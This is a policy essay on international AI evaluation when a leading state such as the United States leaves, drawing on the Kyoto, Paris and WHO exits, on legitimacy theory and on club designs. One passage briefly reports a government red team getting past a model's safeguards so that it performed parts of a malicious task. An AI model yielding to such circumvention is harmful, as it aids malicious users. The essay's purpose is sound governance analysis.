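What other countries did after the American exits looks better than the simulation in the short run and less reassuring over a decade.

Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* explains that President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 took effect at once because the United States had signed but never ratified it. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by rich countries that together produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%. Without the United States, the other countries had 64%, which was still enough. Without Russia as well, they would have had 47%, and the protocol could not have entered into force.

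Russia could therefore block the protocol by itself. The other countries had already agreed to more generous credits for forests, which helped Russia, Japan and Canada. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. When a leading state leaves, the next most important members become harder to do without and can ask for more concessions. The EU and Britain could probably gain similar leverage in an AI arrangement without the United States.

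No large group of countries followed the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, although Australia also refused to ratify it until 2007. Staying in required little of China and India, according to a London School of Economics commentary, because the protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. Support was weaker among countries that had to make cuts. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets for the period after 2012.

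The first American exit from the Paris agreement went better. President Trump announced it in June 2017, but the agreement's rules prevented it from taking effect before 4 November 2020. Climate Strategies thought this delay weakened the short-term signal to other countries. In the Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal*, the political scientist Jessica Green expected the exit to unite the other large emitters, though she conceded it might embolden some laggards. The EU, China and Russia had already reaffirmed their support. No other country left before the United States returned in February 2021. The United States left again in January 2026.

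*United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* explains this by arguing that countries base their Paris pledges on their own domestic policies, so an American exit does not undermine them. If that is right, Sælen and colleagues' simulation overstates how strongly countries reciprocate. But staying in the agreement requires little of countries, so it is weak evidence that the exit did no harm, and nobody can observe what they would have pledged if the United States had stayed. The simulated damage also takes many years to appear.

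Other donors easily replaced the small sums. The United States had paid about $4 million a year towards the UN climate secretariat, a quarter of the secretariat's budget, and the American charity Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged $15 million. The American government also withheld $2 billion of the $3 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries. No charity covered that shortfall, although other governments promised the fund nearly $10 billion in 2019.

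Sælen and colleagues cite Kemp's 2017 argument that the Paris agreement might work better without the United States than with it as a reluctant member. The same could be true of a body that writes AI rules by consensus, where the United States could weaken every rule. The argument is less convincing for testing, because the other members cannot produce substitutes for American models.

### The World Health Organization

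President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020, but President Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump began another withdrawal in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%, and China promised an extra $500 million over five years, which is about a sixth of what the United States had been giving per year. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff.

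Argentina announced within weeks that it would leave as well, but most other members stayed. In May 2025 the members adopted a new agreement on preparing for pandemics without the United States, but postponed negotiating one of the hardest parts, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines. The organisation could still produce a treaty text, but it had less money to respond to an outbreak.

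Some technical contact also continued at first. In January 2025, American health officials told their staff to stop working with the WHO, but government scientists still joined its flu vaccine meeting online the next month. An AI arrangement might keep similar contacts if American researchers found them useful and their government allowed it.

### Why AI may be different

*Production is more concentrated in AI than in the earlier cases.* Australia had about 30% of the world's bauxite production, and the United States had about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has around three-quarters of the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers. An American exit from AI testing would therefore be a bigger shock than most earlier exits were.

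*The technology changes faster.* A four-year absence did not make the Paris agreement obsolete. The UN panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between about a hundredfold and four-thousandfold in four years. An institute that lost access for that long would keep its staff and general methods, but its experience would be with models that few people still used. The finding that half of leavers return is therefore less reassuring for AI, because the members can't wait that long.

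*Private companies hold the knowledge.* This could help or hurt coordination. Many American companies and state governments continued to cut emissions after the first US exit from the Paris Agreement, and American developers could likewise keep sending models to foreign evaluators. Several signed the Paris Call without their government. But Washington can forbid the export of a model, whereas it would have found it hard to stop a company from using less coal.

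Governments also have a reason to keep testing AI models even if others stop, because a country that finds a dangerous flaw can immediately warn its own hospitals and banks. By contrast, a country that cuts its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit, because the whole world shares the same climate. Barrett's pessimism about large agreements therefore applies less strongly to testing. It applies fully to work whose benefits everyone shares, such as preventing a pathogen that would spread worldwide.

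### If China is the state outside

China has never belonged to the Network, so the members have already adapted to its absence. They account for about 65% of the notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI attributes to countries, but would account for only about 9% without the United States. In the coverage example, a US departure would reduce the net gain from 3.5 to −2.1. Stanford HAI's counts include many models that are not at the frontier, but they suggest that the Network can manage without one of the two countries and would struggle without both.

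China's absence also does less harm to testing after release, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If they stopped, China's absence would harm the Network much more.

China could weaken an AI agreement by staying out, but the larger danger may be that its absence would give the United States a reason to leave. In 1997 the US Senate voted unanimously against joining any climate agreement that did not place substantive obligations on the major emerging economies, and China was one of the countries it had in mind. An AI agreement that limited American developers but not Chinese ones would probably meet the same objection.

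## What happens to legitimacy when a leading state leaves?

A body that tests AI may keep running after a leading state leaves, but its findings are useful only if governments and companies accept them. Their acceptance depends on the body's legitimacy, but people often confuse two meanings of that word.

### Believed authority and justified authority

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the *sociological* sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the *normative* sense if it actually has that right. When an institution has that right, its officials are morally justified in making rules, and the people under those rules have reasons to follow them even when they dislike a particular one. For example, a developer treats an evaluator as legitimate if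 it delays a release after failing a test it considers too strict because it accepts the evaluator's authority.

Public belief in an evaluator's legitimacy is separate from its right to be obeyed. People might trust an evaluator that secretly invented its results, and millions might reject one that did careful work if a president called it a foreign plot. A leading state's exit can change what people believe within days, but it is less obvious that it changes the evaluator's right to be obeyed.

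A leading state's exit would reduce an institution's legitimacy if legitimacy came from the consent of states, but Buchanan and Keohane reject that view. They argue that a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Consent also means little when a weak country has no realistic alternative. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Barbados would be in the same position if its hospitals needed American AI models that came with American testing rules.

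Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to democracies that respect rights, and presume that an institution is illegitimate without their continuing consent, although a few can stay out. For example, opposition from a democracy fighting an unjust war does not discredit an institution that exists to restrain such wars. On this view, an American exit would count against an AI body's legitimacy, but how much would depend on the reason for leaving. The other members should worry if the United States left because the body hid its methods, but not if it left because an American model had failed an honest evaluation.

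Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests of an institution's legitimacy. It must not persist in serious injustice, it must do more good than the realistic alternatives, and it must live up to its stated goals and procedures. It should also be able to revise its goals when outsiders criticise them. An American exit would mostly affect the second test, because an evaluator with no access to American models may do little good.

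*The politics of legitimacy* (2010) replies that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreements as gaps in knowledge. It would treat their tests as a list of separate values and focus more on who an institution has to justify itself to. The objection is useful for AI because OpenAI, the US government and a patient in Nairobi could each want something different from the same evaluator.

### Where an evaluator's legitimacy comes from

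People judge an international organisation's legitimacy by its procedures, its performance and the identity of its members, according to *Making the Club Stronger* (Ferry, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which draws on research by the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, among others. Procedures cover both who takes part and how they decide, so the table separates the two.

| Source of legitimacy | What it means for an AI evaluator | Likely effect of an American exit |
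|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Countries that only use frontier AI have a say, as well as those that build it | Other countries have a larger share of the say, but Americans have none |
| How it decides | It applies published methods equally to every developer | No American veto, but fewer American experts to find mistakes |
| Results | It finds dangerous models, and developers fix them | It may see fewer of the models that matter |
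| Identity of members | People respect the countries involved | Depends on what each audience thinks of the United States |

Good results may earn an AI evaluator less legitimacy than they earn most organisations. The World Health Organization can show people the vaccines it delivered. If an evaluator persuades a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, the public sees nothing, and people hear about the evaluator only when a bad model gets through. An evaluator therefore has to rely more on fair and open procedures.

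The strong powers that make an evaluator effective could also reduce support for it. In an experiment in Germany and the United States in May 2019, people had less confidence in international organisations with extensive authority over their members. An inspectorate that could enter data centres would have that kind of authority.

### Does an exit empty a body or free it?

Pessimists argue that rules for frontier AI are pointless if they do not bind the people who build it. If 40 countries agree on a safety test and the United States is not one of them, American developers can ignore it at home, and other developers will question why they should comply. The standards body's rulings would then be closer to advice.

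This assumes that the body had authority over the leading state's developers, which a future inspectorate might have but the Network does not. It also assumes that people judge a body mainly by its results. A scientific panel can be right about a danger without US approval, and the UN's panel kept working after the United States voted against appointing its members.

The optimistic argument is that a body can be fairer and more credible once a powerful member can no longer block it. It could publish unwelcome findings about American models, and poorer countries would have less reason to see it as an American instrument. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organisations often survive the loss of an economically powerful member, which is compatible with this argument. But survival is weak evidence of legitimacy, because an organisation can last for decades while few people pay attention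 to it.

The optimists are right only if the leading state was the main cause of the unfairness and no other member can take over its role. Neither is certain. In a body that works by consensus, every remaining member keeps its veto, and in a universal body without the United States, China would probably be the strongest member. The remaining members must also be able to do the work without American models.

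Another reason for caution is Buchanan and Keohane's view that weak states generally have less to fear from a powerful state that dominates an institution than from one that acts outside it. For example, no international body had any say in the American export controls of June 2026.

### What experiments show about exit and confidence

Leaders who leave an organisation seem to persuade mainly their own supporters. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans in early January 2025 and contacted some of them again after President Trump announced the second US exit from the Paris climate agreement. Their article *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) reports that Republican support for the agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower after the announcement. Other events in those weeks might explain some of the fall, and the article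 does not give the number of respondents.

In an experiment in Argentina, Arias and Bassan-Nygate also found that news of the American exit slightly reduced concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the Paris agreement or other international institutions. News that Argentina itself might leave did reduce support, which suggests that people are influenced more by their own government's decisions than by those of the United States.

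Leaving can also win votes. In survey experiments with 1,824 Americans before the 2020 election, Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a hypothetical presidential candidate who wanted to leave flawed international organisations, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that some politicians talk about withdrawing because it appeals to particular voters. Such a politician might pull their country out of an AI body while caring little about how well it tests models.

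An attack from abroad can even help an institution. Ahn (2024), in *Foreign Leaders' Impact on Attitudes Toward the WTO*, showed each of 2,311 South Koreans one of three short news stories. In the first, a foreign leader acknowledged the WTO in neutral terms. In the second, the leader accused it of favouring South Korea, and the South Korean president stayed neutral. In the third, the president defended the WTO against the same attack. Ahn then asked them four questions about the WTO's legitimacy, such as whether its rules were fair.

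The attack made South Koreans see the WTO as more legitimate, whichever party they supported. When their president defended the WTO, his supporters rated it higher still, but opposition supporters rated it lower. Ahn found similar but smaller changes in 8.3 million YouTube comments after real attacks by President Trump and Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister. The South Koreans had a national reason to defend the WTO, because the foreign leader said it helped them. British voters might rally to UK AISI in the same way if an American president insulted it, but they would have less reason to rally to a UN panel.

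Ferry and colleagues studied countries joining rather than leaving. They ran four survey experiments in Italy, Germany and Switzerland about Croatia, an EU member that adopted the euro and joined the Schengen area of passport-free travel in 2023. In the Italian pilot, people who read about this saw the EU as more legitimate than those who did not. Later surveys supported two explanations, that Croatia had met conditions for joining and that Europe faced an outside threat. An AI body might therefore gain some trust by setting conditions for membership, such as having a working test institute. These findings don't show that losing a member does equal damage.

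People may also tolerate other countries' failures better than governments fear. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Respondents cared a lot about what other countries contributed, but the experiment suggested that broken promises elsewhere would not destroy support at home. However, experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States found that people were more willing to back costly climate policies when other countries had them too.

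On this evidence, public confidence abroad would probably not collapse if the United States left an AI body. But climate and trade bodies have been in the news for decades, whereas few people will have heard of the Network. Most people would first learn about it from politicians attacking or defending it.

### Poorer countries and a "performative seat"

Poorer countries complain that they have to follow AI rules written by others. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that technical norms can reflect the priorities of a few actors if standards bodies lack broad representation. He still wants countries with little regulatory capacity to use international standards, because writing their own would be harder. His proposal depends on those countries having a real part in drafting the standards.

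At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that she called agreement among 193 states almost impossible. Her answer was honest but offered those countries little, because a right to attend does not give a country influence if the meeting cannot decide anything.

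A real say for an evaluator would include choosing which dangers to test for. A rich country might start with biological weapons, while Kenya might care more about whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili. People left out of these decisions may also be missing from the evidence. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, on the UN's Global Dialogue, points out that the 2.2 billion people without internet access are largely absent from the data developers use to build AI.

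An American exit would only partly help with this. Kenya would have a larger share of the votes in a smaller body, but that body would have less influence over the models Kenyans use.

### The AI for Good commission

There was a dispute at the same summit over people who do not represent governments. The ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission there with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. The commission has 44 members, according to *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* in the trade publication Compare the Cloud. They include heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE.

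In the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), more than 45 organisations and experts objected that civil society and universities seemed to have no meaningful place on the commission. Many of the organisations work in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The signatories asked for independent members on the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work. They also asked how the commission relates to the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel.

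The letter's best argument comes from the ITU's record. For two decades the agency has promoted multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. The UN has made similar promises about AI. *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026), from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, quotes a UN agreement that calls for "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders". By Buchanan and Keohane's third test, a commission without these groups falls short of principles the ITU has promoted.

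Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people AI has harmed. Evaluators could use these early warnings.

The ITU has a case too. Bogdan-Martin says that no organisation acting alone can put AI at the service of humanity, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Company executives control much of the money and technology that the work needs. The commission's job is to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, and it cannot make rules. ITU's *International efforts on AI and digital tech connect dialogue with action* (2026) also describes the week's events as a way to consult civil society. Nobody elected the groups that signed the letter, so they cannot simply claim to speak for the public.

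Those points are a better argument for giving civil society a small role than for giving it none. The exclusion does less harm in a commission that only gives advice than it would in a body that judged whether models were safe. Even so, starting without civil society has made it harder for the commission to build the trust it wants.

The American and Chinese governments are not members of the commission, but companies from both countries are. A leading state's industry may therefore take part in a body even when its government does not. American voters can at least remove their government, but people in Rwanda or Chile cannot remove the head of Nvidia.

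### Evaluators who depend on someone

An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. A private auditor working for a developer may be free of government control but want to keep its client. UK AISI gets its money from the British government, so it loses no fee if it criticizes a developer's model, but it could lose access to the next one. CAISI needs developers' cooperation, and the White House can also stop it from publishing. The European AI Office can demand access by law, but it answers to the Commission, which has to consider trade with the United States.

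An evaluator under financial or political pressure is less likely to fake a result than to choose an easier test, describe a worrying finding in mild language, or wait until after the model's release to publish it. Each decision can look reasonable, so outsiders would struggle to prove that money or politics influenced it.

Governments can also gain influence by writing the tests. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading work on an ITU system for evaluating AI models. The system builds on a benchmarking standard the ITU adopted in March 2025. Tests developed under Chinese leadership can still be good, and other countries can take part. But if Western governments stay away, they will have fewer chances to correct the tests and more reason to distrust them.

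A leading state's exit tends to make these problems worse. The remaining evaluators would rely more on developers' goodwill for access, because they could no longer ask a fellow member government to help. The evaluator in the country that left would lose foreign colleagues who could vouch for its work.

### Would anyone abroad believe an American or a Chinese verdict?

The nearest polling evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and its companion chapter, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Pew, an American pollster, surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025. According to IT-Online, it surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus 3,605 and 5,023 in two US surveys.

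| Who would regulate AI | Median share who trust it to do so effectively | Median share who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust varies widely around the medians. In Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, at least six in ten adults trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, while people in most of the European countries broadly do not. Only 7% of Japanese and 13% of American adults trust China. But in Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, more people trust China than distrust it, and majorities also trust the EU. The public in these countries seems more open to foreign regulators than their governments' complaints about exclusion might suggest.

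How much people trust a country on AI also follows their general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trust it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Presumably few of them have studied American AI policy, so a better test method would probably not change many minds.

Pew asked about regulation, not testing, and a foreign official may judge a technical report more carefully than the public would. Suppose a regulator in Brazil thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A competent evaluator fails 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, it would pass 40 dangerous and 760 harmless ones, so a pass should lower the regulator's estimate from 20% to 5%.

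Now suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator passes every model from the evaluator's own country. The expected number of passes rises to 120 dangerous models and 780 harmless ones, so a model that passes still has about a 13% chance of being dangerous. If the regulator instead suspects that the evaluator fails every model from a rival country, the main effect is to make a fail less informative.

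| What the regulator suspects | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5% | 80% |
| 50% chance that the evaluator passes everything | 13% | 80% |
| 50% chance that the evaluator fails everything | 5% | 30% |

A verdict against the evaluator's apparent interest keeps its full value. If CAISI failed an American model, or a Chinese institute failed a Chinese one, Brazil could believe it almost as readily as one from a neutral body. It should be more doubtful when either country passes its own models or fails its rival's. Those are the verdicts a national evaluator is most likely to publicise, and CAISI's job includes looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

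The calculations depend on the regulator knowing the direction of the bias. The White House has quarrelled with Anthropic, so if CAISI failed one of Anthropic's models, foreigners might suspect a political motive even though the company is American.

Foreigners who doubt a verdict could settle the matter by repeating the test, which is easier for Chinese models with published weights than for most leading American ones. They may trust an American verdict more at first, but they would find it harder to check.

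## Which arrangements could work with a leading state outside?

When a leading state stays out, the other governments still control what companies may sell in their own markets. They could use that control to accept each other's test results, to certify whole countries or to penalise outsiders. They could also make agreements directly with foreign developers, or pool their bargaining power.

An imaginary model called Heron helps to compare the first three designs. Its developer is based in a leading state outside the arrangement and wants to sell the model in Japan, Canada, Brazil and the EU, which have all joined.

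### Accepting each other's test results

Under mutual recognition, Heron would go through one set of tests instead of four:

1. The members agree on test methods and on how to report results.
2. An accreditation body checks that each evaluator can apply those methods properly.
3. The developer gives one accredited evaluator, say Japan's institute, a version of Heron without its filters.
4. The institute tests it and sends a report to all the members.
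5. Canada, Brazil and the EU accept the report without repeating the tests.
6. Each member decides whether Heron can go on sale.

The outside state can block step 3 by forbidding the developer from sharing the unfiltered version with foreigners. The members could then refuse to admit an untested model, although only the EU currently has strong legal powers to do so.

They might get around the block by accrediting a private evaluator in the outside state. Its staff would test Heron there and send only the report abroad. To stop this, that state's government would have to suppress a report, which is harder to justify than blocking the export of a model. The external auditors that developers have promised to hire under the White House accord could fill this role if they were allowed to report abroad.

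Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory used agreed methods and met agreed standards of practice. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. This arrangement would suit AI, because Brazil could accept Japan's finding that Heron raised novices' success rate by six percentage points and still set a stricter limit than Japan's.

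Getting regulators to trust each other's inspectors is harder. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator didn't finish approving every EU country's inspectorate until 2019. There are far fewer AI institutes to approve, and several have already run tests together, but there is also much less time to approve them.

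*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the IEC's system for electrical products, in which testing bodies review each other's work and countries may not test a product again. The ban stops a government from using extra tests to harass a foreign company. For AI, a limit of perhaps three evaluators per model would protect the developer while still allowing a second opinion.

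The likely members don't yet agree on which models to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares countries that matter in AI other than the United States and China. Nearly all of them address the same four functions in similar terms, but they differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define the models they cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. Heron could therefore need a test in one member country but not another.

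*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments write international standards into their own laws and put AI provisions into trade agreements. It cites an estimate that compatible rules could raise cross-border AI services by 11–44% a year. If even the low end is right, Heron's developer would have a commercial reason to cooperate, whatever its government thinks. United Nations University proposes that developers seeking market access be required to keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. A passport would save evaluators time, but someone would still have to check its accuracy.

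### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would check whether each government had adopted a minimum set of rules and could enforce them. In one version, a country would have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Each country's regulator would deal with its developers, so foreign officials would see fewer of the developers' secrets. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

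Members would then ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries. As in Belfield's plan, they could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

The outside state can block this process at the first step by not letting anyone inspect its regulator. Heron would then fail without being tested, however careful its developer was. The developer could try to train its next model in Canada, but its home government might stop it from exporting the chips or the code.

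The ban would also reach well beyond Heron, because Trager and colleagues want it to cover goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI. If a carmaker used Heron to write its brake software, members would have to turn away the cars. This would be a severe penalty, but customs officers cannot see which model wrote a piece of code. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

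Two older systems have been cited as encouraging precedents. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the aviation body ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' laws against money laundering, found 76% of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% ten years earlier. Better aircraft explain part of the fall in accidents, and the FATF figures mostly measure whether countries have the right laws, which many apply poorly.

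A more serious problem with these examples is that the United States belongs to both systems and provides much of the pressure to comply. Its aviation regulator can bar airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards, and banks everywhere worry about losing access to dollars. An AI scheme without the United States would need to get that pressure from another market, probably the EU's.

The strongest version of Trager and colleagues' proposal would require each member to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. Governments put off punishing outsiders because it usually takes political effort, but this rule would make the punishment automatic, so they would need that effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that if a key market left, the others might follow until only a weaker agreement remained, or none. With the leading state already outside,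 the EU would be such a market. If European companies wanted Heron badly enough to win an exemption, Japan and Canada would have little reason to keep enforcing their own bans.

Certification therefore seems better at spreading good rules among countries that want to trade with the members than at making up for a leading state's absence. Trager and colleagues would themselves consider starting with a small group and adding countries later.

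### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked how countries that cut their emissions could make others want to join them. In his simplest model, a country acting alone charges its polluters a carbon price of

share of world output × global damage per tonne of CO₂.

If ten equal countries face global damage of $25 per tonne, each charges $2.50, a tenth of what would be best for all of them together.

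Members of Nordhaus's club would all charge at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows his estimates for the United States if the agreed price is $25 and all other high-income countries are in the club.

| Tariff on outsiders | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | Stay out, by $8.2 billion |
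| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | Join, by $44.1 billion |

Nordhaus then ran a model of 15 regions with 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 or 3% were enough to get nearly all the possible benefit. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join, because the cost of joining rises with the carbon price while the cost of staying out does not. The United States joined in 70% of the 40 combinations that included a tariff, and China joined in 63%.

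The breadth of the tariff mattered a great deal in these results. Nordhaus found that taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, which many economists prefer, did little to attract members. For example, American coal plants produce a lot of CO₂, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border tax would hardly affect those plants.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to allow the tariffs. He calls the results an extended example rather than a proposal for a treaty, and warns that a club could damage the world trading system. A trade war would change all of the figures, so they are best read as evidence about what makes countries join.

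### What would the penalty be in AI?

The narrowest penalty would be to bar untested models from members' markets. This resembles a carbon border tax but should work better, because American developers sell far more of their product abroad than American power stations do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining would cost the leading state $10 billion a year, mostly in delayed releases, and bring it $2 billion in benefits. Its developers earn $20 billion a year in profit abroad. The state does better by joining if the club can put more than $8 billion of that profit at risk, so the members' markets have to supply over 40% of it. If stricter rules raised the cost of joining to $18 billion, the members' markets would have to supply over 80%. A club with stricter rules therefore needs a much bigger market, which is the same difficulty that Nordhaus found at $100 a tonne.

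A ban also lacks the main attraction of Nordhaus's tariff. In his model, a country gains from charging a small tariff, so members are willing to impose it. A country that bans Heron loses a useful product, and its hospitals and software companies will complain. The loss could grow quickly. If the best permitted alternative is six months behind Heron, the UN panel's estimate of the pace of progress implies that Heron can do tasks about two or three times as complex as the alternative can.

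A levy would be easier to maintain. Members could charge a few percent on sales of any model whose developer refuses deeper testing, and spend the money on tests that don't need the developer's permission. They would still have to ban a model that failed those tests, because the levy wouldn't make it safe.

Under such a scheme, Heron could go on sale if its developer paid the levy. The outside state could not block the levy, because members would collect it in their own markets. But members would not learn what an unfiltered Heron can do from the levy itself, which would only give the developer a reason to tell them.

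But the outside state could retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. The chip threat is especially difficult for a club because most members need American-designed chips to run any AI. A club might survive retaliation if its members agreed in advance to share the losses, so that the outside state could not pressure the most exposed member into leaving. Nordhaus's model does not cover whether that would be enough.

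### Agreements between developers and foreign evaluators

An evaluator can also get access directly from a developer, as UK AISI does, without a prior treaty or diplomatic meeting. On 9 June 2026 the leader of its red team announced that the team had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the method sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

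The American government cut off foreign access to the model three days later. SiliconANGLE found no clear link between the two events, and reported that it was a similar finding from Amazon that had alarmed officials. But an evaluator that suspects a link may hesitate to announce the next weakness it finds. It would be safer for both sides to agree beforehand on who learns of a weakness first and when to tell the public.

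A home government can stop these agreements in at least two ways. One is a legal order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. A British evaluator with an office in San Francisco would therefore have lost access too. No contract could have prevented this, because a company cannot validly promise to break the law.

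The government can also ask a company to restrict access instead of ordering it to. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to SC Magazine UK. A company can refuse a request, but it may need the same officials' goodwill later. Requests also leave less for a court or a foreign government to challenge. The directive, by contrast, led Legion, a legal AI company whose Canadian developers had lost access, to sue within two weeks.

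Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the administration's approach as volatile. Part of the pressure to lift the directive presumably came from American customers, who also lost the models because, according to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. But Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a system for checking nationality. If the government issues another directive, the company may be able to cut off only foreign users, and few American customers would have a reason to object.

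The University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A useful guarantee might require 60 days' notice, let evaluators finish tests they have started and protect access to models already on sale. A government could break the guarantee, but only openly, and the other side could withdraw something in return.

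Evaluators could also ask to hold a copy of the model in a secure facility in their own country, because a developer can quickly cut off remote access but cannot easily recover a copy. The developer's government could still forbid the transfer, and it would have good reason to worry about theft, so this seems realistic only for older models. Even an older model would let an institute train staff and develop tests during a long break in access.

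The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* shows how slow the present system can be. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. In the same article, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute calls any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". A few weeks later, the White House dropped its request to withhold models from UK AISI, so he may be too pessimistic about access, but he is right that Britain does not control it.

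### What could middle powers pool?

The main things middle powers can pool are their markets, their positions in the chip supply chain and their capacity to test models. So far they have mostly joined an American arrangement instead. Brookings reports that Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, minerals and energy that Washington convened, has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026, the month its citizens lost access to Fable 5. Brookings thinks that Pax Silica can be useful, especially against Chinese pressure, but that middle powers have not built a framework of their own alongside it.

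*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, recommends four approaches, including specialising in part of the AI supply chain and aligning with one of the two superpowers. These two can conflict, because a country closely tied to Washington will find it harder to threaten American companies.

Some countries seem to hold very strong positions in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. But withholding a machine mostly affects chips made in later years, whereas a developer can cut off a foreign evaluator within a day. Withholding chip-making equipment is therefore a poor response to a sudden loss of access, though the threat of it could help in negotiating a long-term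 guarantee.

Restricting exports to put pressure on the United States may also work only once. The Bennett School (2026) notes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. The United States has much more money to do the same, so the threat of restrictions would stay useful for longer if nobody carried it out.

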